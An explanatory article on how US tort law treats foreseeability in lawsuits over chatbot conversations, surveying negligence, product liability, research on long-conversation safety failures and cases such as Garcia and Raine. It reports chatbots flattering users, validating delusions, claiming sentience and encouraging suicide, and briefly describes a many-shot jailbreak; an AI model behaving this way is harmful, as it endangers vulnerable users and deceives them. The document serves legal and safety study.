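# Foreseeability of Harm from Long Emotional Conversations with Chatbots in Tort Law

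## What must someone who sues over a chatbot conversation prove?

A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can claim damages. Since 2024, people in the United States have brought tort claims against chatbot makers, alleging that weeks or months of emotional conversation with a chatbot caused a suicide, a killing or a mental breakdown. Most of the cases are in California and Florida. Much of the argument is about foreseeability, meaning whether a reasonable person in the company's position would have expected this general kind of harm.

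Long emotional conversations make this question hard to answer because they may contain no reply that is dangerous on its own. When a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to a single question, a jury can judge that answer by itself. But suppose a user writes that nobody understands him, and the chatbot replies that it does and that it is always there. That reply would probably seem kind on its own. Three hundred similar replies over three months might do real damage to someone who has meanwhile stopped seeing his friends, yet a lawyer would struggle to identify which reply caused it.

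In a lawsuit against OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, the parents of 23-year-old Zane Shamblin allege that months of conversation isolated him and made him psychologically dependent on the chatbot, and that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide during a final four-hour exchange, according to *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), a summary of the complaint by the law firm McGuireWoods. Jurors could read a transcript of the final exchange in an afternoon, but no single page of transcript would settle whether the earlier months of conversation isolated him.

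### What a chatbot carries from one turn to the next

A turn is one user message and the chatbot's reply. The language model that writes the replies keeps nothing from one turn to the next. Each time the user sends a message, the company's software gives the model one long text containing the company's standing instructions, the conversation so far and the new message. The reply at turn 400 therefore depends on the 399 turns before it, including the chatbot's own replies. The context window limits how much text a model can take in at once, and when a conversation outgrows it, the software typically drops or condenses the oldest part.

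A new chat would normally start this process from nothing, but many products add stored memory that carries over between chats. The software saves facts or summaries from earlier chats, or searches the chats themselves, and adds what it finds to the text the model receives. A user who wrote about a dead brother in March can then get a reply in June that mentions him.

Plaintiffs treat chatbot memory as a design choice with consequences. Megan Garcia, who sued Character Technologies, the company behind the companion chatbot Character.AI, after her son's death, told the Senate that the chatbots' memory "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids" (Garcia, 2025). This is a plaintiff's description, not a technical one, but stored memory does give a company's systems information about a particular user. The Shamblin parents base part of their negligence claim on such information. According to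 McGuireWoods, they allege that OpenAI accumulated extensive data about their son's suicidal thinking while ChatGPT continued to validate it.

### The elements of negligence

A plaintiff who sues in negligence claims that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, the care that a reasonably prudent person or company would take in the same circumstances. The plaintiff has to prove five things:

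1. The company owed a duty of care to the user, or to the person whom the user hurt.
2. The company breached the duty by taking less than reasonable care.
3. The breach was a cause in fact of the harm, so that without the breach the harm would not have happened.
4. The breach was also a proximate cause, meaning that the link between the wrongful conduct and the harm was close enough to justify liability.
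5. The plaintiff suffered damage, such as an injury or the loss of a family member.

The plaintiff must prove that the defendant's breach was the cause in fact of the harm. Lewis & Clark Law School's *The Prima-Facie Case for Negligence* describes the usual "but for" test, which is whether the plaintiff would have escaped the harm if the defendant had done what a reasonable person would have done. Some courts instead accept proof that the breach was a "substantial factor." In a chatbot case, the jury has to imagine months of conversation with a more careful product and decide whether the plaintiff would still have been harmed.

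*Cabral v. Ralphs Grocery* (2011), decided by the Supreme Court of California, shows how the elements apply to an ordinary road accident. To eat a snack, a supermarket chain's truck driver had stopped beside a freeway where signs allowed only emergency parking. Adelelmo Cabral veered off the road at speed, hit the back of the trailer and died. His widow sued. The jury found that both drivers had been negligent and that each driver's negligence had been a substantial factor in the death. It assigned 90 percent of the fault to Cabral and 10 percent to the truck driver, so the widow received about $475,000 of the roughly $4.8 million in total damages.

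She brought a wrongful death claim, in which close relatives sue for their own losses from the death. In a survival claim, the dead person's estate sues as the person could have if they had lived. Shamblin's parents bring both kinds of claim.

### Strict product liability

Families usually add a claim of strict product liability, which does not depend on how careful the maker was. The plaintiff must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co* (Tobriner, 1978), the leading California opinion on defective design, jurors "must focus on the product, not on the manufacturer's conduct".

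Ray Barker had been lifting lumber on sloping ground with a high-lift loader. The load seemed to tip, he jumped clear, and a falling piece of lumber struck him. His expert testified that the loader should have had outriggers, stabilising arms that reach the ground on either side. The manufacturer's expert answered that a loader on suitable terrain did not need them. In a negligence case the jury would go on to ask whether Lull's engineers had acted reasonably in leaving the outriggers off. In strict liability, evidence that they had been careful would not save a loader whose design was defective. (How a court tells whether a design is defective, and whether a chatbot is a product at all, are separate disputes.)

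It is doubtful that a plaintiff in California who cannot prove a product was defective can sue for negligence instead, and a decision in August 2026 made it more doubtful. In *Gilead Tenofovir Cases* (Groban 2026), the plaintiffs had taken an HIV drug that they conceded was not defective, but argued that the manufacturer had negligently delayed a safer one. Justice Groban, writing for the Supreme Court of California, observed that negligence claims over a product generally require proof of a defect, and expressed "substantial doubt" that drug makers owe any wider duty over development decisions. The court left open whether such a duty could ever exist. A plaintiff who claims that a company designed its product negligently will therefore usually have to prove both carelessness and a defect, whereas strict liability does not require proof of carelessness.

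Foreseeability still plays a part in strict liability. Under one of the tests in Tobriner's opinion, a design is defective if the product is less safe than ordinary consumers expect when used in a way the maker intended or should have foreseen. A company that should have expected people to use its general-purpose chatbot as a confidant therefore could not defeat a claim under this test merely by saying it never intended that use.

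### Where foreseeability enters

In negligence, foreseeability is relevant to duty, breach and proximate cause, but it raises a different question for each. Zipursky (2009), in *Foreseeability in Breach, Duty, and Proximate Cause*, complains of the word's "accordion-like meaning". The judge decides whether there was a duty, while the jury normally decides breach and proximate cause, unless the evidence is so one-sided that reasonable people could not disagree.

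Judges decide duty for a whole category of conduct. In California everyone owes a general duty of reasonable care, and a court makes an exception only after weighing the Rowland factors, named after a 1968 case. Three of them concern foreseeability and the closeness of the connection between conduct and injury. The other four concern policy, such as the burden on defendants and the prevention of future harm. In Cabral's case the Supreme Court of California relied on the fact that vehicles do leave freeways and hit things parked beside them, and considered it irrelevant to duty whether the truck stood six feet from the traffic or 26. A judge in a chatbot case would likewise consider a kind of product and a kind of harm, rather than what a particular user typed.

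A defendant may owe no duty even when the harm was foreseeable. In *Vasilenko v. Grace Family Church* (2017), a car struck a man as he crossed a five-lane road from a church's overflow parking lot. The church did not dispute that this type of injury was foreseeable. The Supreme Court of California still held that the church owed him no duty, largely because it had no control over the road or the drivers and could do little to make the crossing safer.

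Florida judges use the idea of a "zone of risk" to decide whether a defendant owed a duty of care. In *McCain v. Florida Power Corporation*, a man's trenching machine had cut an underground power cable, by some accounts in an area the company had marked as safe. Justice Kogan (1992) wrote for the state's supreme court that a company that creates a general, foreseeable threat of harm to others owes them care, and that the duty grows with the risk. He called this duty requirement a "minimal threshold" for "opening the courthouse doors".

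The Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of American tort law that judges often consult but need not follow, takes the influential view that judges should not consider foreseeability at all when deciding whether a defendant owed a duty. It reasons that how foreseeable a risk was depends on the facts of each case, so a judge who rules "no duty" because a harm was unforeseeable has made a decision that belongs to the jury. California still considers foreseeability when deciding duty, as the Supreme Court of California acknowledged in a footnote.

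Breach is where the details count. The Restatement's drafters name three main considerations: the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity and the burden of precautions. These go back to a formula by Judge Learned Hand, under which a defendant is negligent if

$$B < P \times L$$

where $B$ is the burden of the precaution, $P$ the probability of harm without it and $L$ the size of the loss. With millions of users, even a tiny $P$ for each of them can add up to a number of expected deaths. But $B$ grows as well, since a safeguard that interrupts conversations will interrupt a great many harmless ones.

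Zipursky points out that the word "foreseeable" changes the formula. Jurors weigh the probability and severity of harm that a reasonable person would have foreseen, not what is known in hindsight. It makes no difference whether anyone at the company actually saw the risk. The drafters add that reasonable care sometimes includes trying to find out how likely an injury is. A company that never tested long chatbot conversations therefore cannot assume that its ignorance will protect it.

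Proximate cause narrows the question to the injury that happened. Kogan asked whether McCain's injury was foreseeable or a freak accident. The power company could be liable without having foreseen exactly how the injury would happen. Although the accident may have been the first of its kind, the court reinstated the jury's verdict for McCain. A chatbot company whose only defence is that nobody had been hurt in quite this way before can expect the same result.

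The Restatement prefers a different test, under which a defendant is liable only for harms that result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful. In its example, a father hands his child a loaded gun, and the child drops it on someone's foot. The father is not liable for the injury, even though it was foreseeable that the child might drop the gun. Giving a child a loaded gun is wrongful because it might go off, and an unloaded gun would have hurt the foot just as much. Under this test, a plaintiff in a chatbot case has to identify the risk that made the design careless and show that the death or breakdown resulted from that risk.

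### The stages of a lawsuit

A case begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff describes the injury and explains how the defendant caused it. In federal court, the defendant generally has 21 days to respond. Before answering the allegations, it can file a motion to dismiss, which asks the judge to throw the case out. California's state courts call their version a demurrer. If the defendant argues that the complaint states no valid claim, the judge assumes the facts in it are true and decides only whether the law would then give the plaintiff a remedy. At this stage, nobody has testified and the company has not presented its evidence.

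If the claim survives, the case moves to discovery, where each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions, some of them under oath. This stage matters more than usual in chatbot cases because the company holds its own test results and internal warnings, while a family may already have the transcripts from the user's account. After discovery, either side can move for summary judgment, arguing that no factual dispute is left to try and that the law favours it. If neither side wins that way, the case goes to trial, where the plaintiff must show that the defendant's responsibility is "more likely than not", according to U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases*.

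The losing side can appeal. Appellate judges decide questions of law, including whether the defendant owed a duty, without deferring to the trial court. They are much more reluctant to overturn a jury's findings of fact, which stand in California if substantial evidence supports them. A company that loses its motion to dismiss in federal court usually has to wait to appeal. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* notes that the company has no automatic right to appeal immediately.

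A judge who refuses to dismiss a chatbot lawsuit has made no finding about what the chatbot did or what the company knew. When the court largely rejected the motions to dismiss in Garcia's case, the law professor Eric Goldman warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that such intermediate wins might offer "false hope". Courts can also revisit later whether the company owed a legal duty. The negligence claim against Gilead survived a motion for summary judgment in the trial court and again in the Court of Appeal, before the Supreme Court of California held that the company had not owed the duty the plaintiffs claimed.

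Most civil cases never reach a verdict. A judge's ruling ends some, and the parties settle others. U.S. Courts cautions in a guide for journalists that settlement terms and some evidence may not be public. When a chatbot case ends without a verdict, no jury has decided whether the harm was foreseeable.

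## How does a long conversation become dangerous, and how often?

OpenAI warned in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 26, 2025) that as a conversation with ChatGPT grows, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". ChatGPT might correctly point someone to a suicide hotline when they first mention intent, but after many messages give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. A plaintiff could cite this warning as a plain description of the hazard. But OpenAI wrote only that it had "learned over time" about the problem, and the date it learned would matter to a family whose relative died before that August.

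OpenAI did not say what causes the decline. Researchers have proposed several mechanisms, and more than one may operate in the same conversation.

### Why safeguards weaken as a conversation grows

Developers make a model safer by scoring its replies to example prompts and adjusting it towards the better ones. Many of these examples are short. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) repeats a common criticism that, in both training and testing, developers often show the model one crisis message and grade one response. Such training teaches a model little about how to respond at turn 300 of a conversation in which no single message looks like a crisis.

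Models also do worse at ordinary work when they receive a task in pieces over several messages. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) reports an average performance drop of 39 percent across six kinds of task, based on more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models. Models that made a mistake early tended not to recover. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026), scores on maths problems partly recovered when the experimenters removed the model's earlier replies from its input. Neither paper is about emotional conversation, but the same thing could plausibly happen there, because if a chatbot agrees with a false belief at turn 20, its input at turn 21 includes that agreement.

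*"AI Psychosis" in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) describes the underlying process as in-context learning, a language model's ability to adapt its replies to patterns in the text it receives. The model gives a pattern more weight as more of it accumulates. This lets a chatbot pick up a user's tone and interests, but it also makes some jailbreaks possible, meaning tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. In one, an attacker fills the context window with examples of forbidden replies until the model produces another. Weeks of conversation inside a delusion may have a similar effect, even though the user isn't attempting a jailbreak. The original ChatGPT could take in only about 3,000 words, so it soon lost the earlier part of a conversation. Some newer models can take in more than a million tokens, which are words and fragments of words.

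### Agreement, persona drift and memory

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. Training can encourage it, because developers rely partly on people's ratings of replies, and people often like agreement. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found that conversations with the chatbot Claude that risked distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. Two of the paper's four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. A company that trains on such ratings without correcting for this may therefore reward replies it should discourage. OpenAI encountered this problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model for being too sycophantic.

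A chatbot can also slip out of character. After its first round of training, a model can imitate almost any speaker, and developers then train it to play a helpful assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, another project with Anthropic researchers, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured how firmly three models stay in that role. They had each model play up to 275 characters, such as a reviewer or a ghost, and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it writes. They subtracted the average activations for the characters from the average for the assistant to get a direction they call the assistant axis, which they could use to measure how assistant-like any later reply was.

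Next, the researchers had other AI models pose as users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The replies stayed close to the assistant end of the axis when the subject was coding or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. The models were more likely to answer harmful requests when they were far from the assistant end. In one conversation, Llama 3.3 70B ended up encouraging a simulated user's suicidal thoughts.

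Where a reply fell on the axis depended mostly on the user's latest message rather than the number of turns, and practical questions could bring a model back towards the assistant. On this evidence, emotional conversations are risky because the user keeps sending the kind of message that pushes the model out of its role. The drift is partly preventable. When Lu and colleagues kept the activations within the assistant's normal range, harmful answers to a set of jailbreak prompts fell by nearly 60 percent, and scores on tests of ability did not fall.

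Stored memory can carry a theme, and the chatbot's agreement with it, from one chat to the next. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 American college students use a chatbot for two weeks. The researchers then asked five models for advice on personal conflicts, with and without information about each student, and checked whether the advice ever faulted the person asking. When a model received a condensed profile of the student, similar to what memory features store, overly agreeable advice increased by 45 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) found more sycophancy with memory systems than with plain chat history. The software's selection of what to remember raised it substantially.

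The last mechanism is the user's growing isolation from other viewpoints. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) proposes a sequence in which someone starts with harmless questions, begins to seek the chatbot's approval for odd ideas, and then shuts out other viewpoints until the chatbot is their only confidant. Nicholls and colleagues describe a loop in which the user's messages shape the replies, the replies strengthen the user's beliefs, and relatives and doctors come to seem less credible than the chatbot. Both accounts draw largely on case reports, so they are better evidence that this can happen than of how often it does.

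### What chatbots have done in real conversations

Some of the best evidence comes from chat logs that users gave to researchers. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 users who had reported psychological harm. All 19 logs showed signs of delusions, which are fixed beliefs that persist despite contrary evidence. An AI model labelled every message, and its labels were right 78 percent of the time in a sample the researchers checked by hand.

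The chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70 percent of their messages and presented themselves as sentient in 21 percent. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages. Conversations also lasted more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. This is a correlation. The romance may have prolonged the conversations, or it may have grown out of the user's absorption in them. The median conversation had only 14 messages, but some users exchanged tens of thousands within months. A safeguard applied to each chat separately could miss most of these users' history.

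Moore and colleagues checked by hand every message that the AI model had labelled as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts, and confirmed 69 about suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56 percent of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated it in 10 percent. It did worse with the 82 messages about violence towards others, discouraging it in 17 percent of cases. The paper is inconsistent about how often the chatbot encouraged violence, giving 17 percent in one place and a third in others.

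Many of the 19 came from a support group for people harmed by chatbots, so these percentages cannot be applied to ordinary users. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced as ChatGPT's default model.

### How newer models behave

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on logs from 18 of these users. They gave a model the real conversation up to one of the user's messages, scored its next reply, and then returned to the original transcript for the following message. GPT-5.4 showed delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming to be sentient, in 16 percent of scored replies, compared with 50 percent for GPT-4o. But newer and larger models were not always better. Claude Opus 4.7 expressed romantic or personal attachment about twice as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

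The researchers also varied how much of the earlier conversation a model received. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the rate at which models failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0 to 41.1 percent with 350 additional messages. This comes close to directly measuring the decline that OpenAI had described a year earlier.

The test may understate the problem. GPT-4o behaved much better in the replay than the chatbots had in the original conversations, most of which were with GPT-4o. The researchers had picked harmful conversations, which would explain some of the gap, but the replay also left out memory and the company's standing instructions. Most researchers test models through the programming interface for software developers, and *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) points out that they almost never test the apps people use to chat.

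Longer conversations make some models less safe, but not all. Nicholls and colleagues had a researcher play Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. They recorded 116 turns between Lee and an earlier ChatGPT model, then gave five other models none of the conversation, the first 50 turns or all of it. As the history grew, GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro tended to become less safe, while Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant intervened more strongly. Nicholls and colleagues conclude that the failure is preventable, and a plaintiff could cite the two safer models as evidence that a better design was feasible. But the experiment used only one invented conversation. In *DelusionEval*, which drew on many real ones, GPT-5.4 showed more delusional behaviour as the history grew.

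A chatbot may recognise that a user is ill and still fail to reply protectively. In late 2025, Sterna and colleagues sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one a day, portraying a stressed and isolated man sliding towards psychosis, a loss of contact with reality. Four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, never treated the conversation as a sign of illness. GPT-5.1 Instant consistently treated it as one by day 21 but never advised the man to step away from the chatbot. Claude Opus 4.5 gave that advice from day 7 and remained supportive. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave it on day 3, which the researchers considered premature. They ran the script only once per model, so another run might have produced different results.

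*Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between noticing distress and acting on it. The researchers simulated 4,200 conversations of 16 turns, pairing each delusional user with one who was equally distressed but not delusional. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed a delusion in fewer than 5 percent of turns. Four open models, which anyone can download, did so in 41 to 61 percent. Models recognised distress about equally well in both kinds of conversation, but some were much less likely to direct a delusional user to help. Instructing models to assess the user's distress first did not solve this, but they did better when told to check for delusions and recommend how to respond.

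OpenAI reports progress on its own tests. In October 2025, it said its latest models were over 95 percent reliable in a set of difficult long conversations. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses improved by 50 percent in long conversations involving suicide or self-harm, but it does not give the starting rate. ChatGPT can now also carry short safety notes from one conversation to another, so memory can protect a user as well as reinforce a delusion. OpenAI's account of the risk is now close to the plaintiffs' account. *Our commitment to community safety* says that a single message may seem harmless, while a pattern within or across conversations suggests "something more concerning".

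### How many users show signs of danger

OpenAI published its estimates in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* on October 27, 2025. The last column of the table applies them to the 800 million weekly users that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had claimed earlier that month. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* uses the same method.

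| Possible sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

One person can show more than one sign, so adding the rows together would count some people twice. OpenAI also warned that small changes in how it measures such rare events can change the numbers considerably, and that its detection system wrongly flags some conversations. OpenAI's May 2026 update gave no new estimates of how many users are affected.

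These are counts of people who may be in distress, not of people whom ChatGPT has harmed. Many would have been suicidal or psychotic without it, and OpenAI offered no comparison with people who do not use chatbots. The table therefore does not give $P$, the probability of harm in Learned Hand's formula. But it makes it difficult for OpenAI to argue that it had no reason to expect suicidal or delusional users after October 2025.

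Anthropic's figures are for conversations, not people. Sharma and colleagues had AI models classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. In 0.076 percent, they found a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for instance because Claude had confirmed a delusion. About one conversation in 300 showed severe user vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. At these rates, 100 million chatbot conversations a day would include about 76,000 with severe potential for distortion and 300,000 with severely vulnerable users.

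Signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048 percent of the conversations. The researchers consider this a minimum, since misled users often do not realise it or do not return to say so. They also looked at each conversation separately, so they could not detect a belief that had developed over several months of chats.

### Whether the conversations harm people

Simulations can show what a chatbot writes to a vulnerable person, but the evidence on what happens to the person afterwards is weaker. "AI psychosis" is not a recognised diagnosis, and *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) uses the term "AI-associated psychosis" instead because nobody has yet established that chatbots cause it. Nicholls and colleagues say it is not yet possible to separate the cases that chatbots caused from those they worsened or merely coincided with. Some patients had earlier psychotic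 or mood disorders, while others had no psychiatric history.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report a joint experiment by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voice modes, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversation. On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the four weeks and spent slightly less time with other people. Because every participant used a chatbot, the researchers could not rule out other causes for these changes, such as holidays or the time of year.

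In a randomised trial, people who used ChatGPT more each day ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less social. This finding is the most useful to plaintiffs, but time spent was not randomised. Participants chose how long to talk, and lonely people may simply have talked more. Those randomly assigned to personal conversations ended up slightly lonelier than those assigned to open-ended ones, but also less dependent on the chatbot. The average participant used it for about five minutes a day, so the trial provides little evidence about people who spend whole nights talking to a chatbot.

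*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI for about a year. Sustained companionship with a chatbot predicted lower well-being, and a decline in contact with other people accounted for the link, consistent with the theory that users withdraw from others. But only 439 of the original 1,182 participants completed the second survey, though the researchers adjusted for the dropouts. The study also did not randomly assign participants to have a companion.

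The evidence of cause and effect is firmer for harms much less serious than a breakdown or a suicide. In the experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic chatbot became less willing to repair it, for example by apologising. They also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more than a less agreeable one and were more likely to say they would use it again. These effects appeared across a broad population, not only among vulnerable people.

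Chatbots can also help. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders improved more with a therapy chatbot than on a waiting list. Fang and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that chatbots can reduce loneliness and may help prevent suicide. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the AI companion.

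The same review covers a study of students who used a companion chatbot. Ninety percent of them were lonely, a far higher share than among comparable students. If lonely and distressed people seek out chatbots, heavy users will be worse off than other people even if the chatbots do them no harm. That pattern would help plaintiffs argue foreseeability, since a company that knows who is drawn to its product can expect vulnerable users. It would also help the company argue that a particular user was in danger before using the chatbot.

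## What have the lawsuits alleged, and what have courts decided?

A chatbot company can answer almost any of these lawsuits by arguing that the user was already in danger. Some complaints support that argument more than others. Megan Garcia alleges that her 14-year-old son became withdrawn within months of downloading Character.AI. But the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself after months of conversation with ChatGPT, acknowledges that his mental health had been declining since 2018.

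None of the main cases had a reported verdict by early December 2026. Of these, only Garcia's case has a detailed ruling on whether the law recognises the claims. The table's descriptions of the conversations come from the plaintiffs.

| Case | User | Conversations, as alleged | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | Sewell Setzer III, 14 | About ten months, mostly with characters from *Game of Thrones* | Most claims survived motions to dismiss in May 2025; parties disclosed a settlement in principle in January 2026 |
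| Raine v. OpenAI | Adam Raine, 16 | About seven months, beginning with schoolwork | Part of the coordinated San Francisco cases; no reported ruling on the claims |
| First County Bank v. OpenAI (the Adams case) | Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams | Hundreds of hours over several months | Part of the coordinated San Francisco cases; no reported ruling on the claims |
| Lyons v. OpenAI Foundation | Soelberg, who also killed himself | The same conversations | Federal judge refused in April 2026 to defer to the state case; no reported ruling on the claims |
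| Gavalas v. Google | Jonathan Gavalas, 36 | About two months, beginning with help with writing | No reported ruling on the claims |
| Habib v. OpenAI | Mathias Habib, 15 | Use from 2023, with suicidal messages from late March 2026 | Part of the coordinated San Francisco cases; no reported ruling on the claims |

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Garcia sued in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida in October 2024. She named Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, which had close ties to the company. The long account of her son in the court's 2025 order, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, comes from her complaint, whose factual allegations the judge had to assume were true when ruling on the motion to dismiss.

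Sewell Setzer III downloaded Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters, in April 2023, when it was rated for ages 12 and up. He tried characters that posed as a teacher and a licensed therapist, but mostly talked to ones based on *Game of Thrones*. In his journal he wrote that he could not go a day without the character Daenerys and felt he had fallen in love with her. He spent more time alone in his bedroom and quit his school basketball team. His parents took him to a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder. The therapist did not know about the chatbot and blamed social media.

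In February 2024, Sewell's parents confiscated his phone. Five days later he found it, told the Daenerys character that he loved her, and promised to come home to her. The character asked him to come as soon as possible. He took his own life moments later.

Garcia's case depends on the ten months before that last exchange, when Sewell told the character that he felt meaningless in a cruel world and would "keep living" so that they could be together again. On its own, the last exchange could be mistaken for a love scene in a fantasy story. The company could also use the messages in its defence, arguing that talk of coming home was part of the role play and gave no sign of what he was about to do.

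Garcia's complaint alleges that Shazeer and De Freitas developed a conversational model called LaMDA at Google and sought to release it to the public in 2021. Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies, and some of its employees worried that users might "ascribe too much meaning to the text". The two men left that November and launched Character.AI about a year later. If Garcia could prove this, jurors might infer that the founders had heard about the danger before Character.AI had any users. In August 2024, Character Technologies announced a $2.7 billion deal that gave Google a licence to its model, and Google rehired both founders.

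The defendants argued mainly that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred all of Garcia's claims and that Character.AI was not a product. Google also argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app. On May 21, 2025, the judge let most of the case proceed against both Google and Character Technologies. The surviving claims included wrongful death and a violation of Florida's law against deceptive trade practices, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). The judge dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, which requires outrageous conduct that is deliberate or reckless.

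In January 2026, Garcia, Character Technologies, its founders and Google told the court that after mediation they had agreed in principle to settle. Reports that the court dismissed the case that October remain unconfirmed. Unless the settlement fell through, no appeals court will review the May 2025 order. Other judges may find its reasoning persuasive, but they do not have to follow it.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

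On October 12, 2026, Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its debts. The company said in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it wanted to sell itself under court supervision and would wind the platform down if it found no suitable buyer. It blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". KSL's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to sell some assets for $20 million* names Walt Disney as the buyer.

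It is unclear how much the lawsuits contributed to Character.AI's bankruptcy filing. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* notes that several families had sued over teenagers who died by suicide or harmed themselves. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing in which the company listed its high costs first, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". That wording does not show that the lawsuits alone would have led to bankruptcy.

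The bankruptcy may matter more to families with claims than its cause does. A Chapter 11 filing automatically pauses most lawsuits against the company, and plaintiffs must compete with its other creditors for whatever money is left, so even a family with a strong case might recover only part of what it is owed. The pause normally covers only the bankrupt company, so a family that has also sued Google can still pursue a much richer company. This gives plaintiffs a practical reason to sue investors and business partners along with the company that ran the chatbot.

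### Raine and the coordinated ChatGPT cases

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco on August 26, 2025, the day the company published its warning that safeguards can weaken in long conversations. They allege that Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and later confided in it about wanting to die. They also allege that it encouraged him and gave him practical help before he died in April 2025. OpenAI denies that it caused his death. The warning came four months after Adam died, so his parents will need earlier evidence, probably from inside the company, to show what OpenAI knew while he was using ChatGPT.

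Seven more lawsuits, including the Shamblin family's, followed in November 2025. Their plaintiffs asked California's courts to coordinate all eight cases, which means putting related lawsuits from different counties before one judge. OpenAI supported the request. Matthew Raine, Adam's father, opposed it, and so did First County Bank, which is suing for the estate of Soelberg's mother.

Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request in the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (February 2026). By then four more cases had been added, making twelve. The proceeding is called the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases, or JCCP 5431. Murphy's order also paused every case until a judge took over the group and barred further challenges to the complaints in the meantime, so a family that wanted an early ruling on whether its claims were valid had to wait.

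The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) describes how the original eight cases differ. Four include a claim of negligence per se, which treats breaking a safety law as proof of carelessness. Five concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. In the other three, Allan Brooks, Hannah Madden and Jacob Irwin are suing over harm to themselves. They can testify about what they came to believe and why, but a jury in a death case has to infer this from transcripts and from relatives who may have known nothing about the conversations.

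In their petition, the lawyers blame the same features of ChatGPT in all eight cases: a memory that stores intimate details, humanlike mannerisms, heightened sycophancy, a tendency to keep the conversation going and constant availability. They allege that these features made users psychologically dependent on the chatbot. Tech Justice Law, one of the organisations representing the plaintiffs, says in its *Case Update* that the coordinated cases arise from GPT-4o.

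These common features are a good reason to have one judge handle the cases, but they do not show that each user was harmed in the same way. The petition states that ChatGPT "can cause psychosis in unsuspecting users", a stronger claim than the research supports. Even if the plaintiffs prove that GPT-4o was defective, each will still have to prove that the defect caused a particular death or breakdown.

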